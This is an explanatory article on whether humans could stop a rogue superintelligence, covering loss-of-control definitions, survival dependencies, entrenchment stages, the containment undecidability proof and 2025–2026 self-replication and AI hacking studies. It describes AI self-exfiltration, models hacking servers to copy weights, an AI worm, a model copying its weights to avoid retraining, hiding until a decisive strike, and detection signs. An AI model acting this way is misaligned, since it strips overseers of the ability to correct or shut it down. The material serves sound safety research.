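# Could humans stop a rogue superintelligence that controls weapons, networks and production?

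## What "rogue superintelligence" and "stopping it" mean

A rogue superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, far more capable than any person, that operates outside human control. AI safety researchers and some defence analysts ask whether people could stop such a system once it had begun to act against them. The answer depends largely on what the system controls. An AI running on one room full of computers would be easier to stop than an equally capable AI that also directs drones, runs on machines in dozens of countries and operates the factories that make its spare parts.

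The most common reply is "just unplug it". This works for a program on a known machine with a cooperative owner, however intelligent the program is, because a computer needs electricity to run. Joshua Keating pointed out in Vox that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI could copy itself onto any servers it could reach, so shutting it down might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. A company can still switch off its own model in every data centre where it runs it, but copies on machines that the company does not run or does not know about are harder to stop. Unplugging also fails if nobody realises in time that it is necessary, or if nobody dares to cut the power because the same cable supplies a city's hospitals.

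### The terms

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy, persuasion and engineering. Artificial general intelligence is a lower standard. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

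Today's AI models are files of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who can copy the file and run it has the AI. Running it takes compute, the processing power that mostly comes from specialised chips. Many models now work as agents, meaning that they take actions by themselves, such as running programs or sending messages, to complete a task. Copying could give an AI an advantage over human organisations, which cannot duplicate their best strategists. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a 2023 post by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that an AI could copy itself onto any number of computers it had access to, and that the copies could share what each had learned over fast connections.

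A rogue AI is an AI system responsible for a loss of control, whether or not it intends harm. Bengio uses "potentially rogue AI" for any autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, even if it has not yet done so. Others reserve "rogue" for a machine that actively fights its overseers. The broad sense is more useful for discussing how to stop an AI, because a system that blocks its own shutdown to finish a harmless task is as hard to shut down as one that is hostile to people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also separates such behavior from hostility, arguing that more resources or continued operation may help an AI complete almost any task. It adds that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

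### Control that is costly to regain, and control that is gone

By the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, loss of control means that nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system any longer, and that people could get control back only at extreme cost or not at all. A chatbot that threatens its users is far from meeting this definition, because its developer can still withdraw it at modest cost.

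Other researchers define loss of control more broadly. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) count it as starting when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Apollo Research, a safety lab, distinguishes three degrees. "Deviation" does little damage and is easy to end. "Bounded" loss of control does severe damage, but people can still interrupt it. "Strict" loss of control does severe damage and is hard to interrupt. Because these definitions differ, people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

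The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a scheme of emergency planning on this distinction. If regaining control is extremely costly but possible, it helps to have a plan for who decides, what to shut down first and how people eat in the meantime. If it is impossible, only work done beforehand can help. Gruetzemacher calls this work resilience. It aims to change physical and institutional conditions so that people could recover from a scenario that would otherwise be unrecoverable, though the damage would still be ruinous. One example is a rule, built into hardware, that robots stop working unless human-controlled equipment renews their authorisation at intervals. Under this rule, an AI might still seize a robot fleet,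 but it could not keep it for long.

I would not rely too heavily on the boundary, if only because nobody could tell during an incident which side of it they were on.

Gruetzemacher considers the most drastic shutdowns, those of power and production, impossible or nearly so. The harm from a shutdown also varies by country. A country with food stocks and hand-operated water pumps can get through a month without networks, but in a country without them, the same month may do more harm than the AI does.

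### What an AI needs to keep running

However capable it is, an AI depends on physical things, and these give people something to aim at. Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies":

- data centres, which hold the chips that run the model
- networks, which connect its copies to each other and to whatever they act on
- autonomous robots, which give it hands
- production, which replaces chips, machines and parts as they wear out
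- power generation and distribution, without which none of the others works

The five are ordered roughly from least to most collateral damage if people shut them down. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI needs all five to function globally, but only some of them to survive in one place or region. This makes it harder to defeat an AI by cutting off its resources, because a copy that only has to wait could do so with a generator and a few racks of chips, without a global network.

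Losing some of these dependencies would stop an AI sooner than losing others. A data centre without electricity or backup power stops at once, whereas an AI cut off from new chips could run for as long as the old ones lasted. Some dependencies are also harder to hide. Bengio estimated that a cluster of 10,000 chips, of the kind that trained the leading language models of 2023, draws on the order of a million watts, compared with about 12 for a human brain. Electricity metering would reveal a load that large. Running a single copy of a model takes far less power than training one, so metering is better at detecting large operations than small ones.

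People depend on most of the same infrastructure that a rogue AI would need. Supply chains run on digital networks, and medical equipment and the supply of food and water require electricity. Gruetzemacher expects that authorities may often be unable to tell which machines a rogue AI is using, and would then have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. The difficulty of stopping a rogue AI depends largely on entrenchment, or how deeply AI is built into systems that people cannot do without.

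### Four things that "stopping" can mean

In the narrowest sense, stopping an AI means halting one system by ending the program or cutting power to the machine. Success is easy to check if there is only one copy.

Containment is wider, and means halting a rogue AI's activity and spread without necessarily destroying it. Gruetzemacher accepts that a contained AI may survive on disconnected machines, provided that it can no longer operate freely. Neutralisation means removing the AI and its copies so that normal operation can safely resume. Proving that no copy remains is much harder than finding one. The difference between containment and neutralisation matters when the networks come back on, because a dormant copy could start again and leave people back where they were before the shutdown.

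Recovery comes last and has to repair the harm done by both the AI and the countermeasures. Gruetzemacher would consider a recovery inadequate if it quickly restored electricity but concentrated power or closed off later choices. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a recovered civilisation need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, so long as it keeps the capacity for a viable human future. By that standard, people could stop a rogue AI and still lose a great deal, and few would call it a victory if they contained the AI but never recovered.

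### Four stages of control

How much of this remains possible depends on how far the AI has got. Four stages mark the main losses on the human side.

1. The AI runs only on known hardware. Its operators can end the program or cut the power, and the damage from doing so stays within one facility. Nearly every human option is open, and the main risk is that nobody uses one in time.
2. The AI has spread over networks, onto machines whose owners may not know that they host it. Switching off one site no longer settles anything. People can still sever connections and deny it compute, but they need the cooperation of many companies and states. Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump here, since an AI that has got beyond one data centre is unlikely to have stopped at two or three.
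3. The AI commands armed force. Until now anyone could walk up to a switch or a power line. An AI with weapons can defend those places, or threaten reprisals against people who approach them, and human forces may have to fight their way to a circuit breaker.
4. The AI sustains itself without people, because machines under its direction generate its power and make its replacement parts. Strikes, blockades and patience all stop working. Only physical destruction of what it has built, or some flaw in the AI itself, would then end its operation.

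These stages need not occur in order. A military that gives an AI control of its drones reaches the third stage while the model still runs on known hardware. The *International AI Safety Report* highlights such choices: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a different scale, on which level 5 is a fundamental compromise of control with few options for containment. The institute expects the loss of control to be gradual. People might move from one stage to the next through a series of purchases that each seem sensible.

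Gruetzemacher treats capability and entrenchment as separate scales, so a later stage does not always mean a more capable AI. A swarm of fairly simple agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and household devices could be very hard to eradicate. A highly capable system that escaped an hour ago, and has not yet set up spare copies, still depends on hardware that people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls that short period the "self-exfiltration window", and it is probably the best chance anyone would get to stop a highly capable AI that had left its original machines.

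### Where the worry comes from

In 1872, Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* raised the prospect of machines overtaking people. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, cited it in a lecture around 1951, where he said he expected machines to take control at some stage. In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, he suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled as a species.

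Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, saw that people might not recognise the strategic moments in time. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from checkers programs that could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Wiener argued that such machines act faster than their makers can understand what they are doing, so the power to intervene doesn't help. He compared the overseer to a patient who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his legs. "We may not know, until too late, when to turn it off," he wrote. In his simplest example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier, although nothing in the factory resisted being stopped. Wiener still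 expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level of reasoning for a long time, though that level would steadily rise.

The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough for world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Gruetzemacher uses the phrase for the threshold beyond which people cannot regain control.

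### How capable AI is in late 2026

Leading models now work as agents, alone and in teams, on long programming and research jobs. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, found that the length of task agents can complete had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that pace, it would more than triple in a year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, notes that agents have shown high levels of autonomy in cyber operations and, in certain scenarios, some use of abilities that undermine control. It describes this as evidence about component capabilities, not full loss of control. In October, Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They rated autonomous replication, the ability that would carry an AI into the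 second stage, only "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results. Their evidence covers models only up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what the best systems of December 2026 can do. In one earlier laboratory study, a model that had the chance copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. There is no known case of a rogue AI that commands armed force or keeps itself supplied without people.

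## How far superior intelligence decides a contest with humans

Nobody has seen a superintelligence fight for control, so claims about who would win rest on argument. The best-known pessimistic case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the control of advanced AI for two decades. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI built with anything like present methods would end up with goals nobody intended, and that people would then lose to it. The second claim needs separate support, because an AI could have bad goals and still be too weak to act on them.

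### The case that humans would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the AI would win, but do not claim to know how. Some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are not. An ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will go. A beginner who plays Stockfish, the top chess program, can foresee losing but not the moves Stockfish will make. MIRI's statement *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025) builds on the chess comparison. It adds that the real world offers far more kinds of move than a chessboard, so defenders who anticipated a hundred lines of attack would still miss most of the possible ones.

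MIRI argues that a superintelligence would have advantages beyond better planning. At minimum, MIRI imagines the AI as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which would give them about two hundred years of work each calendar week. MIRI expects the AI to win through better technology, as a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one. In this scenario, the AI would make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it could strike decisively. It could also prepare many takeover plans at once, and only one would have to work. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon.

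Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running it, so whoever has just trained a human-level AI already has enough chips to run an enormous number of copies. If training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and one copy needs 10^14 operations a second, the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year, which is nearly the population of the United States. Karnofsky thought that this many copies could earn money, do research, recruit human allies and set up their own hardware in places that people could not easily attack.

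The exact figures matter less than the ratio between the computing power needed to train a model and the power needed to run it. But all these copies would at first run in a few buildings owned by their opponents. They would also share any blind spots the original had, so 300 million of them might make the same mistake at the same time.

### What planning is worth against a material advantage

Chess normally starts with equal forces, but a grandmaster who starts a queen ahead, with plenty of time to think, should beat the best chess program, even though the program calculates better on every move. People would start with a much larger advantage over a newly escaped AI, since they would control the power stations, the weapons and the chips that the AI runs on. Sienicki and Sienicki treat resources and coordination as separate from intelligence for this reason. The human advantage would shrink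 with each later stage of AI control.

The comparison with chess odds understates the AI's chances in one respect. A chess player can't recruit the opponent's pieces or invent new kinds, but a real AI could buy or build more resources, persuade people to help it, and invent technologies its opponents had never seen.

War also limits what good planning can achieve. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that adversaries in war quickly learn to avoid being predictable. If one player hides a coin in one hand, chosen by tossing a second coin, another player guessing the hand will be right half the time, however intelligent the guesser is. A commander who moves missile launchers between shelters at random gets the same protection. But an opponent with enough warheads to hit every shelter has no need to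 guess, and the main worry about superintelligence is that it would remove the need to guess in a similar way.

### How much speed buys

Thinking faster shortens only the thinking part of a project. Suppose a new weapon takes nine years to design and one year to test physically. At ten thousand times human speed, the design would take about eight hours, but the tests would still take a year, so the whole project would go only about ten times faster.

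MIRI concedes that physical steps limit how much faster thinking can speed up a project, just as a car a hundred times faster would not let anyone shop for groceries a hundred times faster. It replies that a fast thinker would treat every project the way engineers treat a space probe, with long planning, simulation and very few real tests. It also expects a superintelligence to prefer very small machines or engineered microorganisms, because experiments on small things finish sooner. This seems right for some technologies and doubtful for others. Nobody knows how much of the work would still have to be done physically, and the answer could determine whether humans have weeks or years left.

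MIRI also claims that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the discussion under *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, a reader called this an exaggeration. A reply offered a milder version, in which people usually cannot compete after "just a handful of years". Chess took longer, as programs played complete games in the 1950s but first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997. People could see which dangerous abilities were arriving if AI took years to go from first doing a task to outstripping them at it, but probably not if it took weeks.

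In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI's effects can spread only as fast as people and organisations change. With Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace more than capability does. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and war and politics are among the most open-ended tasks.

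The argument from slow adoption concerns institutions that choose whether to adopt a technology. A rogue AI would not wait for their approval, but it would start with whatever access they had already granted. Slow adoption would leave it with fewer drones, factories and control rooms to take over, so the argument applies more to what the AI controls at the start than to what happens afterwards.

### Limits that no intelligence removes

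Some obstacles remain however intelligent the opponent is. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, sets out a framework for identifying them. Their colleagues Vermeer and Heitzenrater have since tried to base defences on such limits. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* draws on computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world.

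Their worked example has two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add a layer each time. They take the keys offline, shield the room against radio signals, change to codes designed to resist quantum computers and finally use a one-time pad. A one-time pad combines each bit of the message with one bit of a random key that is as long as the message, and Alice and Bob never use the key again. For every possible message of that length, exactly one key would have produced the intercepted text. All keys are equally likely, so the intercepted text gives AIvan no information about which message Alice sent:

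P(message | intercepted text) = P(message)

No amount of intelligence can extract information that is not there. AIvan could still steal the key, or persuade Bob to read the message aloud. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion may fail, that each attempt risks detection, and that requiring several people to authorise an action makes persuasion harder. They present the reliability of such safeguards as a hypothesis for engineers to test. The hypothesis is plausible for a missile launch code but less so for a whole economy, where millions of people have some kind of access.

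Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos would make some events unpredictable even to a mind with arbitrarily great computing power, as long as it obeys the laws of physics. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. An AI whose takeover plan spanned several years would have to improvise along the way, as people do, though probably faster.

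Arguments from computational complexity are less convincing. Some critics have concluded that AI will be weak because many planning problems become intractable as they grow, but a rogue AI would only need a better plan than its opponents had. Delivery firms, for example, plan good routes through many towns even though finding the shortest route is intractable in general. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that the critics also overlook extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

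### One route, many steps

MIRI points out that only one of an AI's plans has to work, so defenders would have to stop all of them. If an AI had 20 independent plans, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The sum holds only if a failed attempt doesn't hurt the AI's later chances. If each plan also carried a 10% chance of exposing the AI, it would get through all 20 unnoticed only about 12% of the time, and exposure might end the remaining plans. The plans also wouldn't be independent, because one defence, such as cutting off the AI's chips, blocks many of them. And each plan has several steps, all of which have to work.

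In 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether one would try. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. Vermeer described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

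The team thought some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, because populations are too dispersed and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, with isolated communities as the main obstacle. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but deliberately producing much stronger greenhouse gases could.

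According to the team, any such AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and keep going without human labour once society had collapsed. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but that it is "not absurd" to think AI could do it.

MIRI would object that the study tested known methods, whereas a superintelligence might find others. MIRI also expects that self-replicating machinery could kill people as a side effect by heating or polluting the planet, even if the AI did not aim for extinction. That scenario requires an industry that runs without people.

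Humans could lose to a superintelligence without going extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse, in which survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation, and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but have lost all influence over the future and any way of regaining it. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, as people delegate more and more decisions to AI. Being spread across the world protects humans well against extinction but hardly at all against disempowerment, because a few institutions in a few capitals make most of the decisions that matter.

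### What the conquests show

Writers who expect humans to lose often cite historical conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital, a city of perhaps 200,000, fell. The story suggests that a small group with better weapons and organisation can bring down an empire.

Allies and disease complicate the comparison with Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital in June 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. His force survived because the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, took it in. Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, and most of the army that besieged the city in 1521 was indigenous. An AI could also recruit allies, because human societies are at least as divided as Mexico was, and a government losing a war might well accept an AI's help.

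Pánfilo de Narváez had much the same equipment as Cortés when he landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, but only four of them came back. The expedition had found no emperor to capture, no powerful ally and not enough to eat. Cortés's success is better known than Narváez's failure, so the familiar examples overstate how reliably a technological lead wins.

At Hastings in 1066, two armies of similar size fought for most of a day. The Normans had cavalry and more archers, and the English had marched south after fighting another battle less than three weeks before. King Harold's death decided who would rule England as well as who won the battle, because no other leader managed to rally the country, and William was king by Christmas. Hastings is better evidence about centralised authority than about intelligence, because it shows that an attacker who removes the few people who can give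 orders may not need to defeat anyone else.

None of these conquerors was more intelligent than the people they conquered, so the cases cannot show what a large gap in intelligence would do. It might matter much more than steel and horses did. But the conquerors could eat local food and did not depend on their enemies to survive. A superintelligence would run on machines that humans built, and they might be able to stop it by closing the power stations that supply it.

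### Why a visible rogue AI is probably a weak one

An AI that expects its position to improve has a reason to delay a revolt. If people catch one in open revolt, it has probably misjudged its strength or had to act early, perhaps because its developers were about to replace it. It might also care little about the future and so see little reason to wait.

This creates a selection effect. Suppose that of 100 rogue systems, 90 are too weak to win and ten are strong enough. If half of the weak ones and one of the strong ones reveal themselves, people will see 46 rogue AIs, 45 of them weak, and defeat nearly all of them. Of the 54 still hidden, nine, or one in six, could win. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever stronger systems are better at hiding or more willing to wait. A long run of victories over visible rogue AIs would therefore be poor evidence that humans could defeat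 the hidden ones, even though it would be good evidence about the next visible one.

In his companion essay, *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, Karnofsky expects some warning signs even from AIs that practise deception, but thinks the signs could easily be confusing and ambiguous while companies hurry to deploy. That matches the selection effect, because any clear signs would come from systems that were about to lose anyway, leaving the unclear ones to come from systems that stayed hidden.

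Waiting is also risky for an AI, however. It may be discovered or retrained, or a newer model with different goals may overtake it. When developers replace their models every few months, each model has less time to wait. This pushes some systems to act before they are ready, which is dangerous for people nearby but better than letting the systems choose the moment.

### What the undecidability proof shows

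A sound mathematical proof has been used to argue that a superintelligence cannot be contained, but the proof shows something narrower. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that limits inherent in computing make containment impossible in principle. When a journal published the work in 2021, the Max Planck Society described such control as "fundamentally impossible" in its press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

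It builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's output is "halts", and halts if H's output is "runs forever". H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

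Alfonseca and colleagues reduce this problem to the problem of detecting harm. Suppose someone had a program called Harm that could always tell whether running a given program would hurt people. Take any program T and input x. Write a new program, W, that first runs T on x in a sealed simulation, where it can affect nothing, and then does something harmful. W reaches the harmful step only if T finishes, which means that

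Harm(W) = yes if and only if T halts on x.

Anyone who had Harm could therefore solve the halting problem for every T and x by building W and running Harm on it. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. A guard that simulates an AI and stops it if it would do harm has the same problem. Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, explained that an observer would not know whether the guard was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI.

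The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to analyze. Anyone can see that a program that prints one word and stops will do no harm. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point about complexity theory, whose results concern fully general solutions and leave open whether someone can solve a single case in another way. The proof also doesn't rule out a cautious checker that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, and almost certainly any AI as large and opaque as today's models.

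Real computers also differ from Turing's idealised machine in having finite memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so without outside interference it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and a checker could in principle find out which. This does not help in practice, because even a few hundred bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Most importantly, the proof concerns prediction, and a power cut stops a program whether or not anyone can predict what it would have done next. The theorem also applies to an ordinary laptop, which people can still switch off. It does rule out an automatic guard that would shut an AI down whenever it was about to do harm and at no other time. Any real guard will sometimes stop a harmless system or miss a dangerous one, so people have to decide beforehand which error they would rather accept.

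## Networks: how an AI could spread and keep running

An AI would have to run on other machines to survive a shutdown by its developer. It would need a copy of its weights, enough suitable chips to run them, money to pay for the chips or stolen access to them, and a way to stay unnoticed.

### What each copy needs

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models on guarded servers, and customers use the models over the internet. Such a model would have to copy its weights out of its developer's systems before it could run anywhere else.

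Chips are a more lasting problem. To run at a useful speed, a language model needs all its weights in fast memory, and most office computers, phones and routers have far too little for a capable model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two open-weight Chinese models. Qwen3.5-122B needs two Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs one older A100, at $1 to $2 an hour. Running one copy for a year would therefore cost about $44,000 to $70,000 for the larger model and $9,000 to $18,000 for the smaller one.

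A skilled programmer earns more than that, so an AI that could sell programming work under a false name might pay its own rent. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that buy their own servers. A person starts the first agent, and its descendants inherit economic settings meant to let them survive and grow without further help. The researchers ran the agents on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server rental market. The servers distribute files and need no AI chips, so the experiment is about whether software can do its own purchasing and doesn't show whether an AI could earn enough to keep itself running.

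Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that malicious software running on stolen chips costs the attacker nothing for each further machine. But Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable over the internet and are insecure enough for current open-weight models to break into. Keeping control of the chips may be harder than finding them, because they are expensive and their owners have reason to check who is using them.

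### Why a large model is harder to hide than ordinary malware

WannaCry, a worm (malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine), encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and took up a few megabytes. The weights of the AI model Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, tens of thousands of times as much. Sending them over a connection that carries one gigabit a second takes at least 16 minutes.

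Ordinary malware can sit on an old office computer for years and use almost no power, whereas an H100 chip running an AI model can draw 700 watts. A model too big for one chip needs several, with fast connections between them. Chips scattered across household computers can share the work, but only slowly.

Air and colleagues list the signs that would reveal a copy: large file transfers, unusual patterns of chip use, new programs that serve a model, and scanning of the network. But companies that work with AI produce most of these signs every day. The copies in the tests also moved their weights and set themselves up in different ways, so defenders could not have found them all by searching for one fixed pattern. A large model could probably hide best at a company that already runs large models, though that kind of company is also the most likely to know how its chips are being used.

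### What the replication tests measured

In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench in 2025, a set of tests that divides replication into obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, installing them on new chips and continuing to run there. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But AISI scored the parts separately, so the results did not show whether a model could complete them all in sequence.

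In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested these steps together by telling models to break into a server, copy a full set of weights and supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 attempts (19%) and Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48 (33%).

The models from Anthropic and OpenAI had no access to their own weights, so they had to install Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. These rates measure skill at installing a model, but a rogue AI that could only install somebody else's model would leave behind a weaker system that lacked its training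 and had, at most, its instructions.

In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B started on one machine and copied itself to three more, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The four machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers stopped the run while the last copy was still working.

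A simple calculation shows how much depends on how fast people find the copies. Their number grows if each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it:

R = new copies per hour × hours before removal

A replication in these tests took 30 to 60 minutes. If each copy makes one attempt an hour and a third of attempts succeed, defenders would have to remove the average copy within three hours to keep R below 1. At 6%, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate at the third machine in a chain, they would have about 17 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

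The calculation is alarming mainly because it assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines with the right chips. The test servers each had one easily exploited weakness and no defences, and the model had the name of its target. Only a small fraction of servers on the real internet have suitable chips.

Guan and colleagues tested how an AI worm spreads when most machines lack a chip that can run its model. They released the worm on a sealed network of 33 servers, office computers and small connected devices, all with common weaknesses, and let it run for seven days. Over 15 runs, it gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip. When it took over a machine with a suitable chip, it installed another copy of the model there, and infected machines without such a chip sent their requests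 to that copy. If defenders had removed the few machines with suitable chips, the worm would have had no model to use on the rest.

The worm also read published warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. WannaCry could exploit only the weaknesses its makers had programmed it to use, and a patch for the main one had been available for months. Patching one weakness blocks only one of an AI worm's routes, and organisations cannot safely wait as long to install patches. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so its success is weak evidence of how long it would have lasted against people looking for it.

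All these tests measured what a model can do when told to copy itself. There is less evidence on whether a model would try without being told. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate without such documents was 0.5%. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, although success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

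Better evidence may not arrive in time to be useful. Uuk and colleagues rated replication "speculative" based on models from no later than mid-2025. They argue that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions. Releasing a self-copying AI onto the open internet to measure its spread, for example, would be irresponsible. Meanwhile, according to Air and colleagues, Anthropic removed replication in 2026 from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI no longer delays releases because of it.

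### How AI-assisted attacks stand in late 2026

An AI that spreads by theft can reach only the systems it can break into, and the best models have become much better at breaking in over a matter of months. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had fully compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although AISI had planted no route in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

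KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and that its fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most real company networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

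In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien. The models are not known to have copied themselves.

Most attacks so far come from people using AI as a tool. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It found that the attacks used no new kinds of weakness. The tools were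 faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them, but they were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect until someone builds quieter ones. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

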